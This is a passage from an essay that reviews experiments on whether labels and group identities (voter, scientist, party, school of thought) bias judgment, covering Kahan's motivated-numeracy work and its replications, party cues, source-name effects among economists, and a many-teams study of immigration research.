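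Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020), in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, met both objections. They chose a major election, the 2016 presidential race, and fixed their analysis in advance. People took the survey online, as in the original experiments, and took it the day before the election. The noun group was slightly less likely to vote than the verb group.

| Experiment | People in the two groups | Voted after "be a voter" | Voted after "vote" |
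|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan's team, California, 2008 | 88 | 95.5% | 81.8% |
| Bryan's team, New Jersey, 2009 | 214 | 89.9% | 79.0% |
| Gerber and colleagues, three primaries, 2014 | 4,468 | 30.1% | 31.1% |
| Gerber and colleagues, presidential election, 2016 | 1,678 | 75.9% | 78.5% |

Allowing for chance, the 2016 result is compatible with anything from a loss of 6.5 percentage points to a gain of 1.3. In the three states where the race looked closest, turnout in the two groups differed by less than a point. Turnout in the noun group was 11 points higher than in the verb group in Ohio but 10 points lower in California. With seven states, a few large differences will arise by chance, and these shrank when the researchers adjusted for age, education and past voting.

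So the noun probably has little or no effect on turnout. In *Big if true*, Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026) think the whole idea that voters' behavior depends on minor stimuli is fragile.

In the 2014 experiment, people who heard the noun version gave more favorable answers to seven of the ten questions about voting, but they voted no more often than the others. The experiments with aliens and national teams measured only what people said, so their effects might not extend to behavior either.

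Being a voter may still mean something to people. Everyone in the 2016 experiment was on the electoral register, and about 78% of those who got an unrelated survey about shopping voted. Many of them had probably thought of themselves as voters for decades. The noun reminded them of a label they already had, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of the label itself.

### Scientists and experts

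In *Subtle Linguistic Cues Increase Girls' Engagement in Science* (2019), the developmental psychologist Marjorie Rhodes and her colleagues tested how a noun label affects children. They invited some children to "be scientists" and others to "do science," then observed how long each child kept going at a science game. Girls kept going longer when they had been invited to do science. The group reported a similar advantage for "doing science" in a 2020 field experiment in prekindergarten classrooms.

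If willingness to keep working on something is a form of curiosity, the label made these girls less curious. A likely reason is that a child who is being a scientist, rather than doing science, may conclude from a wrong guess that she isn't a scientist. A girl who already thinks scientists are usually men would reach that conclusion sooner.

These girls seem to have given up on something because the label didn't feel like theirs, whereas critics of labels, such as Paul Graham, usually worry about people who hold on to a label and defend it. Graham exempted "scientist" as harmless, but even a label with no doctrine can discourage someone who doubts that she deserves it. An adult who takes up Stoicism and then loses her temper once in traffic might likewise decide that she isn't a Stoic and stop reading Epictetus.

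The history of the voter experiments is a reason for some caution about any large effect of a single word. But a five-year-old has had much less time than a registered voter to decide what kind of person she is, so a word from an adult may well affect her more.

In *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition* (2015), Victor Ottati and his colleagues assigned people a feeling of expertise rather than a label, for instance by letting some succeed on a quiz about politics while others failed. Those who felt like experts gave more closed-minded answers about how they treat other people's opinions. Ottati called this "earned dogmatism." His explanation was that society allows experts to be more dogmatic than beginners, and that people who feel like experts take advantage of this.

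In 2018, Robert Calin-Jageman published replications of some of these experiments. He found the effect with some ways of making people feel expert but not with others. This makes it hard to say that feeling expert closes people's minds, because the effect should not then depend so much on how the experimenter produces the feeling.

Even a solid effect would need careful interpretation. A cardiologist can reasonably spend little time on a stranger's theory of the heart, because she has heard most such theories and knows what is wrong with them. Someone who has just got some quiz questions right doesn't have that knowledge. The harm would come from feeling more expert than one is, which a label could encourage. For example, a student who starts calling himself an Austrian economist after reading two books may feel that he has an answer to every question about inflation.

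### From ten minutes to twenty years

A real label could affect people much more than these assigned ones. Nobody on Team Spain had friends on the team, a salary that depended on it or a published defense of it to retract. Kahan expected loyalty to distort judgment because people can lose more by being disloyal than by being wrong, but participants in these experiments lost nothing by being disloyal.

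A bias that is hard to detect in one sitting can also build up over time. Suppose a Keynesian starts at even odds on some tenet, and whenever a finding should halve her odds, she divides them by only 1.8. After one such finding she is 36% confident instead of the correct 33%, a difference most experiments would miss. Over the years she reads twenty such findings and twenty that should double her odds, and she does double them each time. She ends up 89% confident, while a fair reader would be back at 50%.

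The same bias hardly matters when the evidence is lopsided. If thirty of the forty findings go against the tenet, she ends up with odds of about 44,000 to 1 against it. A fair reader would be even more certain, but the difference has no practical effect. A slight loyalty does the most harm on questions where the evidence stays close to balanced for a long time, as it often does in economics and ethics.

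None of this happens if a label only raises people's initial confidence in a theory. Someone who starts out 60% confident and weighs all forty balanced findings fairly will still be 60% confident at the end. So whether the small effect in the Niffite experiments would grow over a career depends on whether participants would also weigh later evidence in their theory's favor.

A new label may also have more influence than an old one. People who know nothing about Niffites have little to go on except whose theory it is. An economist with twenty years in a school has data, colleagues who will check her work and perhaps a reputation for being right, so the label should influence her less. She may also know her school's weak points better than its critics do.

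Experiments that assign labels by chance measure their effect on people who didn't choose them, whereas real Stoics and libertarians chose theirs. Perhaps labels most affect the people who are most attracted to them. Or perhaps many people join a school without much commitment, and those who find that it restricts their thinking leave within a year or two, so the members who remain are the ones it harms least.

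The "minimal group effect" is people's tendency to favor a group to which an experimenter has arbitrarily assigned them. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008* proposes to measure this effect in more than 200 people in each of more than 50 nations, and to compare it with their bias toward a first cousin and toward people of their own nationality. If those who favor an arbitrary group most also favor their relatives and compatriots most, laboratory teams would be a better guide to real loyalties than they seem. But people can favor a group without believing what its members say.

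An experimenter could study schools of thought more directly by giving a few hundred volunteers the same year-long course on Stoicism, including objections to it, and asking half of them, chosen by coin toss, to call themselves Stoics throughout. At the end, everyone would read a well-designed study which found that imagining misfortunes in advance, a Stoic practice, makes people more anxious. The experimenter would then compare how far each group changed its mind.

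## Experiments on people with political identities

A woman who has been a Democrat for thirty years has something to lose by changing her mind, unlike anyone on Team Spain. Experimenters can't randomly assign her to a party, but they can randomize which evidence she sees. If people like her read figures correctly more often when the figures support their side, something about their politics is affecting their judgment. It may not be the party label, since Democrats and Republicans also differ in their opinions, their values and the sources they trust.

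### A table that misleads at a glance

The best-known experiment of this kind is about gun control. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, asked 1,111 American adults to interpret the results of an invented study. Some of them read that researchers had compared cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that didn't, and had counted how many in each group saw crime rise or fall over the next year. One version of the results looked like this, except that participants did not see the last column:

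| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The right answer is that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime fall. Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban (75%) and in 107 of the 128 without one (84%). At a glance, the ban seems to have increased crime, because about twice as many cities with a ban as without one saw crime rise, and among cities with a ban, about three times as many saw it rise as saw it fall.

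A second version had the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer. In two other versions, the numbers described patients who had or hadn't used a new skin cream. Each participant saw one version, chosen at random, and took a nine-question test of numeracy, which is the ability and willingness to reason with numbers.

The experimenters asked people what the study had found, not whether gun bans work. Someone who is 99% sure that bans prevent crime can still see that a particular study found the opposite, so a strong prior belief doesn't justify a wrong answer. It might have if the experimenters had asked people what they now believed about guns.

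Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong, which is worse than random guessing. When the problem was about skin cream, politics made no real difference and numeracy helped a great deal. In that version, 75% of the people in the top tenth for numeracy got it right. When it was about guns, only 57% of the top tenth did.

People did better on the gun-control problem when the right answer suited their politics. Kahan and his colleagues estimated the size of this gap using a single scale that combined party and ideology. It was 25 percentage points among partisans who had got three of the nine numeracy questions right and 45 points among those who had got seven right, so the more numerate partisans were more polarized.

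Kahan's explanation for this result was that numerate partisans used their skill selectively. They stopped after a glance at the table if it gave them the answer they wanted, but otherwise they did the division and discovered that the glance had misled them. Less numerate partisans might have liked to do the same but couldn't. Many scholars had expected skill with numbers to reduce partisan errors, because they thought those errors came from hasty thinking.

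In this experiment, numerical skill helped people mainly when the right answer suited their politics. In those cases, highly numerate partisans were 21 to 32 percentage points more likely to find it than less numerate ones. When the answer didn't suit them, they were only 3 to 11 points more likely, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Skill therefore widened the partisan gap without making people less accurate. That is still disturbing, because it suggests that teaching people statistics would drive the two parties further apart.

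### Does skill make partisans worse?

Ballarini and Sloman published the first challenge to Kahan's result, in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*. They found that people reasoned in a biased way about politics, but they "failed to replicate" Kahan's finding that more numerate people did so more.

Kahan objected that their study was too small and its participants too alike. A blog post, *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), prints the emails that followed. Sloman at first agreed that their result was not a failure to replicate any specific study of Kahan's, and that they could have used more participants and more conservatives. He later wrote that he stood by the report.

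Kahan was right about the sample size. A commenter on the post puts it at 55 people. In the original experiment, the difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 points either way. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the same experiment with 55 people would have had a margin of about 72 points, too wide to detect a difference of 20 points or rule one out. Ballarini and Sloman gave each person more problems to solve, which would have narrowed the margin, but probably not nearly enough.

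Kahan and Peters also wrote a formal reply. According to the summary on Cultural Cognition's *Key Insight* page, which collects papers by Kahan and his co-workers, they made the same complaint in it and reported that they had successfully repeated the experiment themselves. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) report in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* that this second experiment had 1,596 participants.

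The reply was a good answer to small studies, but a large study with a representative sample could still challenge the finding. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) ran such a study, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 Americans from a panel that draws its members at random from the whole population, after one of the original researchers had confirmed that the panel was representative enough. They published their analysis plan in advance.

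Each participant gave an opinion on one of five topics (gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes), took a numeracy test, and read about a study of cities that had or hadn't adopted a relevant policy. The study's table contained the same four numbers Kahan had used, and the right answer again varied at random.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result suited their politics, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2 to 13.5 points. After Stagnaro and his colleagues controlled for people's prior beliefs about the topic, the gap was still about 8 points. Prior beliefs had a separate effect, making people 6 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer matched what they already believed.

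More numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the result suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the gap in performance between results that suited people and results that didn't was 19 points in the lower half for numeracy and 2 points in the upper half. That is the opposite of Kahan's pattern, although the difference between the halves could have been chance. Only taxation produced a pattern like Kahan's, and that could have been chance too.

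The claim that skill makes partisans more biased therefore failed its best test, although the results supported the claim that people's politics affects how they read evidence. Most other experiments that used tables like Kahan's had the same outcome.

Connor and colleagues gave 746 people, mostly British, figures about whether a strict immigration policy reduced radicalization. They found a bias in how people read the figures, but did not find that it was larger among people who were better with numbers. They had planned to test 1,600 people but ran short of money, which makes their study weaker evidence.

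*Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) found gaps of 13 and 14 points between people with opposing outlooks in Sweden. Numerate people were less biased about refugees and crime but more biased about gender quotas. Giving some participants only 45 seconds for each table did not change the bias, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it comes from either careful reasoning or the lack of it.

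*Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence* (McKenna and Dunning, 2024) found in three studies with gun-control data that the bias was unrelated to numeracy or effort. Two further experiments also found no sign that numeracy increased political bias. They are reported in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) and *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024).

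| Experiment | People | Topic | More right answers when they suited people's politics? | Larger gap among the numerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 in the US | Gun control | Yes | Yes |
| Connor and colleagues | 746, mostly British | Immigration | Yes | No |
| Strömbäck and colleagues | 1,207 in Sweden | Refugees, gender quotas | Yes | Smaller on refugees, larger on quotas |
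| Maguire and colleagues | 1,500 in the US | COVID-19 | No | No |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 in the US | Five topics | Yes | No |
| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 in the US | Gun control | Only in part | No |
| McKenna and Dunning | 2,799 over three studies | Gun control | Yes | No |

Researchers disagree about how often earlier attempts succeeded. Stagnaro and his colleagues count one success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results among attempts by independent teams. Three years earlier, Connor's group listed four successes and no failures among the main attempts, but one of the four was Kahan and Peters's own, and two others don't appear in the later count. None of the successes on either list was as large as the 2023 experiment.

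In a more recent study, *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) used news messages instead of tables. They had 504 people in the United Kingdom rate about ten messages each, nearly 5,000 in total. They also measured cognitive reflection (the habit of checking an intuitive answer) and inhibitory control (the ability to suppress a response). People favored messages that suited them, on political and non-political topics alike, and neither ability was strongly related to the size of this bias. If there was any difference on political topics, more reflective people were probably slightly less biased, again the opposite of what Kahan's theory predicts. The results for inhibitory control were inconclusive.

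### What the remaining gap consists of

Attributing the remaining 8 or 9 points to identity may overstate the effect of party loyalty, because people can also favor their own side's answer based on what they already believe about the topic.

That could happen without any loyalty. For example, Olivia thinks there is a 90% chance that a study of gun bans will find that they reduce crime. She knows that when she glances at a table, her first impression is right four times out of five. If her first impression is that crime fell, the odds that the study found a reduction rise from 9 to 1 to 36 to 1, or 97%, and checking would waste her time. If her first impression is that crime rose, the odds fall only to 9 to 4. There is still a 69% chance that the study found a reduction and she misread the table, so she should calculate the result.

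Kahan's table always misleads people who only glance at it. When the right answer fits Olivia's views, her first impression surprises her, so she checks it and corrects her mistake. When the right answer goes against her views, her first impression is what she expected, so she doesn't check it and gets the answer wrong. Checking helps only people who can do the arithmetic, so a group of people like Olivia would also reproduce Kahan's original finding about numeracy. Her only fault is using her expectations to decide when to check, which is a sensible way to check a bank statement.

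Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. Maguire's group ran its experiment in October 2020, just before a presidential election in which masks and lockdowns were bitter partisan issues. Democrats and Republicans still did about equally well on every table, whichever way the result came out. Beliefs that nearly everyone shared did affect the answers. In one table, on the nonpartisan question of whether a dry cough was more common in COVID-19 patients or flu patients, 86% of answers favored COVID-19, regardless of which answer the data supported.

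Yu and Opfer asked people beforehand what effect they expected from gun control or from the skin cream. Numeracy helped people more when the right answer matched their expectation, for the cream as well as for guns. More than half had expected a new cream to make rashes worse. Kahan's original pattern seems to appear even when the question isn't political.

However, their experiment is a weaker test of party loyalty than it seems. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and their politics correlated at only 0.24 with their opinions on gun control. Democrats among them would therefore not have especially welcomed a result favoring gun control, so the experiment had little loyalty to detect.

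Stagnaro's result is harder to explain by prior belief alone, because controlling for it shrank the gap so little. Part of the remaining 8-point gap may still come from prior beliefs that the survey measured badly. A few questions about gun control can't capture everything someone expects from a study of it, and whatever they miss will tend to correlate with the person's politics. But controlling for prior beliefs also hides any influence loyalty had on forming them.

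People may also be giving the answer that supports their side without believing it. The bias shrinks when experimenters pay people to report honestly what they think such a table shows, so some of it is probably this kind of cheerleading. McKenna and Dunning doubt that all of it is, because in their third study the reasons people gave for an answer had some influence when they moved on to other scenarios.

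Their other finding helps to explain why skill makes little difference. People reached the right answer more often when it suited them, but the extra right answers came from invalid reasoning. In the table above, for instance, a Democrat who wants the ban to have worked can point out that crime fell in 75 cities with a ban and only 21 without one. Her conclusion is correct, but this comparison doesn't support it, because more than twice as many cities had a ban as didn't. Finding a convenient pair of numbers like that takes no mathematical ability, and training people in statistics didn't reduce the bias.

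Making the evidence easier to read reduced political bias in one experiment. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave people figures on whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns increased support for extremism, then showed them the same problem again with help. Instructions for doing the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, while printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. People seem to rely on their politics mainly when reading the evidence takes work, and few are willing to say that 75% is larger than 84%.

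This is less reassuring than it sounds, because adding up a column of percentages can't settle whether the minimum wage destroys jobs. Readers of that research have to judge which towns make a fair comparison, how long to wait for an effect and which studies to trust, and at each step they could choose the answer that suits them.

One of Kahan's later experiments comes closer to isolating group loyalty because it changed what a group had at stake. It was about the Zika virus, on which few Americans had a partisan opinion in 2016. According to Cultural Cognition's summary, people who read neutral information about Zika did not divide along cultural lines. People who read that it was linked to global warming did, and the two sides' positions reversed when the information linked Zika to illegal immigration instead.

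Loyalty to a group would produce this pattern, whereas a prior belief about Zika alone would not. But the links also gave people information. Someone who doubts that the climate is warming has grounds to doubt a danger attributed to warming, regardless of group loyalty. The experiment also measured how people felt about the virus, not how well they assessed evidence about it.

### Following the party

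People who misread a table are still looking at the evidence, but a voter who learns her party's position can substitute that position for the evidence.

In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked liberal and conservative students for their opinions of a welfare program. Some read about a generous program and others about a harsh one. When the description didn't mention parties, liberals liked the generous program and conservatives liked the harsh one. When it said where Democrats and Republicans stood, the students mostly followed their own party, and the policy's content had little effect. Liberals supported a harsh program if Democrats backed it, and conservatives supported a generous one if Republicans did.

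The effect appeared even when the students had reason to consider the program carefully, so they were not simply failing to think. Cohen found that their party's endorsement changed what they thought the program was like and which moral values they thought it served. They also denied that their party had influenced them, although they thought party positions would influence other people, especially their opponents. Their denials are another reason to doubt Caplan's testimony about his own labels.

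Some deference to a party is reasonable, as Downs argued. Members of Congress have presumably read the bill, and a conservative who hears that his party supports a generous program may infer that the program has some merit the summary left out. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that such a program is a good idea, and that his party is four times as likely to endorse a good program as a bad one. Its endorsement should raise his estimate to 80% only if he thinks that ratio is sixteen to one; at four to one, it should raise his estimate to 50%. Cohen's students behaved as if they trusted their party at the higher ratio, which few people who follow politics could defend.

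Later experiments found that a policy's content affects people's opinions more than this suggests. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), the political scientist John Bullock gave people a reasonable amount of information about a policy and told them where politicians in each party stood. The information affected their opinions at least as much as the politicians' positions did, and knowing those positions did not stop people from thinking about the policy. Outside experiments, voters who follow their party may do so mainly because they know little else about a policy.

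Bullock's and Cohen's experiments both measured how much a party's position influences people's opinions. The case against labels also depends on whether loyalty makes people ignore arguments. For example, a Republican who knows that Donald Trump opposes a policy might stop listening to the reasons for it.

In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested whether a message persuades partisans less when their own party's leader disagrees with it. The experiment included 4,531 American partisans and used 48 short messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. Some participants read a message, some learned that their party's leader (Trump or Joe Biden) took the opposite side, some did both and some did neither.

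Here are some invented figures for how strongly people support a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives two possible outcomes for people who got both.

| | No message | Message in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's view not mentioned | 50 | 55 |
| Leader opposes the policy | 42 | 47 if people still listen, 43 if they mostly stop listening |

People move toward their leader in both outcomes, but the argument's effect differs once they know he disagrees. If the argument still adds five points, they have treated it and the leader's opinion as separate pieces of information. If it adds only one, the leader's opinion has made them discount the argument.

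The leaders influenced people's opinions, often more than the arguments did. But the arguments were about as persuasive when a leader disagreed with them as when he wasn't mentioned, and this held across issues and groups of people.

This counts against the idea that a party cue distorts how people weigh other evidence. In terms of Bayes' rule, partisans multiplied their odds by one factor for the leader's position and another for the argument, and the first factor did not change the second. They may have given the leader's position far too much weight, but good arguments could still shift their views.

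The experiment has two limits. All the participants were partisans, so reminding them of their leader's view may add little to the effect their loyalty already had. A Republican might discount an argument for higher taxes whether or not anyone mentions Trump. The participants had also agreed to read the arguments. Outside an experiment, a partisan can be willing to consider the other side's arguments but never come across any.

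### Avoiding the other side

In *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure to one another's opinions* (2017), the psychologists Frimer, Skitka and Motyl offered Americans who supported or opposed same-sex marriage a choice. Participants could read statements from their own side for a chance to win $7, or statements from the other side for a chance to win $10. Most people on both sides chose their own side's statements, even though the prize was smaller.

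People expected hearing from their opponents to be frustrating and take effort, and they thought it might harm their relationship with the person speaking. The researchers also checked whether people already knew the other side's views well or were just tired of an election campaign, and found that neither explained the avoidance. Across five studies with 2,417 people, liberals and conservatives were about equally reluctant to hear from the other side.

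These people showed little curiosity about the other side's case, but if one entrant in a hundred won, their choice cost them only three cents on average. Many people would pay that to avoid a few minutes of irritation. They might have chosen differently for $100, or if they had expected to learn something. Eight slogans from the other side of a long-running dispute are unlikely to change even an open-minded person's view.

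The choice also doesn't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the opinion. Ruth, who calls herself a vegetarian, and Hanna, who just doesn't eat meat, might both pay a few cents to avoid a page that mocks meatless food. To show that the label matters, a study would have to find that people like Ruth pay more than people like Hanna, and Frimer and his colleagues didn't make that comparison.

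Some people seem to enjoy being surprised, even by unwelcome news. Kahan and colleagues developed a measure of science curiosity for a study of who watches science documentaries. People tend to exaggerate their interest in science when asked about it directly, so the researchers hid their questions in what looked like a survey of general interests. They also recorded what people did, such as whether they chose to read a science story instead of one about sports.

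According to Cultural Cognition's summary of the resulting paper, *Science Curiosity and Political Information Processing*, science-curious people were more willing to engage with information that contradicted their politics. In one experiment, participants chose between news stories about climate change, some with headlines presenting their findings as surprising. Science-curious people tended to pick the surprising story even when it contradicted their side's view. Partisans' opinions on subjects like climate change usually move further apart as their knowledge of science increases, but survey data did not show this happening as their science curiosity increased.

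Oddly, Kahan found a different pattern for a related trait, "actively open-minded thinking," which is measured by whether people agree that one should consider evidence against one's beliefs. Americans who scored high on it were more divided over climate change than those who scored low. Perhaps people who endorse open-mindedness don't always practice it, whereas the curiosity scale partly measures what people do. Or perhaps open-minded people on each side read more, from sources they have reason to trust, and so become surer of different conclusions without any bias. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations.

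The researchers didn't randomly assign curiosity either. Science-curious people may care less about politics or have friends on both sides, and either could explain why they read more widely. Choosing a surprising story is also weak evidence that someone will judge it fairly. Kahan and his co-workers ended with a list of questions for further research, which seems right for a single finding about a new scale. If the finding holds up, it suggests that curiosity protects partisans and that intelligence helps little. It would also mean that people can identify strongly with a label and still be very curious.

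### From parties to schools of thought

Some schools of thought are much like political parties. Kahan's list of facts that divide the American public includes whether heavy public spending shortens recessions, which is the main practical claim of Keynesian economics. A libertarian or a Marxist reading about the minimum wage is in much the same position as a Democrat reading about guns. A dispute between two theories of perception is different, since most people don't know about it and it doesn't decide elections.

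Kahan himself thinks that identity-protective cognition is rare. He points out that Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, because that belief has never become a sign of party membership. Similarly, a Stoic should be able to read a study about sleep or cholesterol as calmly as anyone else. She has more at stake in a study that finds Stoic exercises useless, where her judgment also matters most to her school.

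The experiments also measured something broader than a label. Kahan's scale averaged people's party and their ideology, so someone who held every conservative opinion but disliked being called a conservative would still score high. Strömbäck's group asked Swedes whether they were more of a "Swede" or a "world citizen," but defined each label by a set of beliefs about whom people have a duty to help, so the answers measured both identity and beliefs. Stagnaro's figure of about 8 points comes from comparing people with similar opinions on a topic but different politics. It is the best estimate available here of what political attachment adds to belief, but a label is only one part of that attachment.

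Members of a school could still learn despite an effect of that size. Suppose a Keynesian reads welcome findings correctly 58% of the time and unwelcome ones 50% of the time, and meets fifty of each. She will conclude that 54 of the hundred support her school, when only 50 do. She could correct for this by remembering how often she misreads such findings, and a colleague who checked her work would catch many of the errors.

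The larger experiments did not support Kahan's claim that numeracy makes bias worse. This matters more for schools of thought than for parties, because schools that study difficult subjects have many clever members. If the claim were true, a professor of economics would be at more risk from her label than a casual follower of the same school. However, the experiments tested numeracy with nine questions or fewer, and no numeracy test measures how many respectable objections an economist has learned to raise against a study she dislikes.

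Schools of thought may have one advantage over parties, because few have anyone with the authority to tell members what to think about a new question. A politician can tell supporters within a day where to stand on a bill, and Cohen's experiments on students show how readily they may follow. Modern Stoics have no such leader, so a Stoic who reads a new study of Stoic exercises has to decide for herself what to make of it, or find out what other Stoics think. But in a university department, the leading member of a school may decide who gets a job, so a young researcher who contradicts him has more to lose than a voter who disagrees with Biden.

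## Experiments and shared-data studies with professional researchers

Economists have the training to examine a claim about economics, so they have less excuse than Downs's voters for going by who made it.

Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, tested whether economists' agreement with a statement depends on whose name is attached to it. Between October 2017 and April 2018, 2,425 economists in 19 countries, most of them academics with doctorates, rated fifteen statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For each statement, the researchers randomly showed economists a mainstream name, a less mainstream one, or no name. Each name came with an affiliation and the title of a publication, which helped participants guess the person's outlook.

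One statement was that economics had made little progress in closing its gender gap, and that "the hurdles that women face in economics are very real." Carmen Reinhart, a Harvard professor who had co-written a history of financial crises, wrote it. Some participants instead saw the name of Diane Elson, a left-leaning British economist and sociologist, with her book *Male Bias in the Development Process*. Women agreed with the statement equally under either name, but men agreed 0.175 points less under Elson's, about a quarter of the gap between men and women who saw Reinhart's name.

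Across all fifteen statements, agreement averaged 3.6 under a mainstream name. Replacing that name with a less mainstream one lowered the average by 0.26 points (0.22 standard deviations), equivalent to about one economist in four moving down a step, such as from "agree" to "neutral." Agreement fell for twelve of the statements. Removing the name lowered the average by 0.41 points (0.35 standard deviations), and agreement fell for all fifteen.

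Yet 82% of the participants said at the end of the survey that people should reject an argument only on its substance. Like Cohen's students, who denied that their party had swayed them, they seem not to have noticed that they were doing otherwise.

### Is a name evidence?

The names clearly caused the difference in agreement, but loyalty to a school may not have been the reason. Javdani and Chang chose dense statements on complex issues because they expected these to bring out ideology. Nobody can check such a statement quickly, so a reader can reasonably give some weight to its author's record.

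The largest drop was for a statement that criticized mainstream economics and its methods. A fair reader might also have trusted that statement less under a less mainstream name, because critics of the mainstream would be expected to make it whether or not it was true. Suppose she starts at even odds and thinks such a critic would make the statement 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so she should end up 53% confident that the statement is true. If she thinks a mainstream economist would make it 20% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false, the ratio is 4, and she should end up 80% confident.

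Javdani and Chang considered whether participants were updating without bias in this way. They reasoned that if mainstream names were just more credible, switching the name should affect economists of all political views equally. The less mainstream names were mostly to the left of the mainstream ones, so ideological bias should produce a bigger drop in agreement among economists on the right. The drop rose steadily from 0.05 standard deviations on the far left to 0.36 on the far right. Economists on the right were also more likely than those on the far left to say that only content should count.

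This is good evidence that participants weren't all relying on the same estimate of each author's credibility. They may still have had different estimates for honest reasons. An economist who is sure that rent control reduces the supply of housing, and who has read six papers by Marxists denying it, has some reason to trust the next Marxist less. If she is wrong about rent control, her distrust is misplaced too, but that would be confirmation bias rather than loyalty to a school. Javdani and Chang count both as ideological bias, because they require an unbiased reader to weigh new information independently of her prior beliefs.

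They also found that experts on a statement's subject reacted to the names about as much as other economists did. This result is harder to explain as sensible deference, because experts should have needed the names less.

### What a rival's name adds

On average, economists agreed more with a claim when it carried a rival's name than when it carried no name. If loyalty to the mainstream made them reject their rivals' claims, they should have agreed less. The table shows how much each kind of name raised agreement compared with no name, in standard deviations, calculated from Javdani and Chang's estimates.

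| Economists | Mainstream name | Less mainstream name |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.35 | +0.13 |
| Far left | +0.33 | +0.28 |
| Left | +0.33 | +0.10 |
| Center | +0.40 | +0.12 |
| Right | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Far right | +0.39 | +0.03 |
| Macroeconomists | +0.20 | −0.14 |

A mainstream name raised agreement by similar amounts in every political group, including the far left. Javdani and Chang call this authority bias, a tendency to believe whatever an authority says, and this explanation fits the results better than loyalty does. A less mainstream name also raised agreement on the far left but made almost no difference on the right.

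Of eighteen research groups, only macroeconomists, who study recessions and inflation, clearly agreed less with a statement credited to a rival than with one credited to nobody. Their field has long been split between "freshwater" and "saltwater" camps, so this may be the effect that critics of schools predict. But with eighteen groups compared, one may stand out by chance.

The comparison with no name is flawed because Javdani and Chang told the people who saw no names that the names had been left out so that readers would judge the content alone. This may have made those readers stricter about every statement. If so, the figures in both columns of the table are too high, and a rival's name may actually have reduced agreement. The gap between the columns is more reliable, because nobody who saw names got the message.

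The experiment therefore shows that economists partly rely on the name attached to a claim instead of examining the claim themselves. It is weaker evidence about the effect of belonging to a school, because Javdani and Chang compared economists mainly by their politics, country, training and research area. The closest group to a school was made up of specialists in the history of economic thought, methodology and heterodox (non-mainstream) approaches. Switching to a less mainstream name lowered this group's agreement by only 0.11 standard deviations, half the average drop. Loyalty would explain the smaller drop, but so would knowing the less mainstream authors' work better.

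### Seventy-one teams with the same data

Bias can do more harm when researchers assess or produce findings than when they fill in a survey. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes an early experiment in which psychologists reviewed a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. The reviewers received identical manuscripts, except that half read that the activists had higher well-being than other students and half read that they had lower well-being. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when it reported higher well-being among the activists.

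Borjas and Breznau wanted to know whether researchers' politics also affects their own results. They used an earlier project by Breznau and two colleagues, in which 158 researchers in 71 teams analyzed the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. Before starting, each researcher said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams then reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, and extended it as they thought best. Their 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

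Borjas and Breznau classed nine teams as anti-immigration and 31 as pro-immigration. They reported that the pro-immigration teams tended to find that immigration increased support for social programs, and the anti-immigration teams that it reduced support. After adjusting for the teams' size, skills, experience and academic disciplines, they estimated the difference at 0.085 points, equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of the estimates to the 63rd. Adjusting for how plausible the teams had found the hypothesis beforehand hardly changed the result. If the result is sound, it suggests that what researchers wanted mattered separately from what they believed.

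A team could get the answer it preferred without doing anything dishonest. It had to decide, for example, whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals, which countries to include, and whether to use the most recent survey. According to Borjas and Breznau, combinations of five such decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. Other participants reviewed the designs without knowing whose they were or what results they had produced. On average, they rated the designs of both pro- and anti-immigration teams lower than those of moderate teams.

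Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers may stop looking once they find a result that makes an appealing story. Olivia made a similar mistake when she checked a table about gun bans only because her first impression surprised her. But the project kept no record of the analyses that teams tried and dropped, so nobody can tell whether the teams stopped looking for this reason.

Breznau and his original colleagues had concluded from the same data that researchers' characteristics did not explain the teams' results. Borjas and Breznau argue that the earlier analysis hid the effect of politics because it compared teams with similar research designs. Such a comparison removes any effect that politics has on results through the choice of design.

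### The four teams

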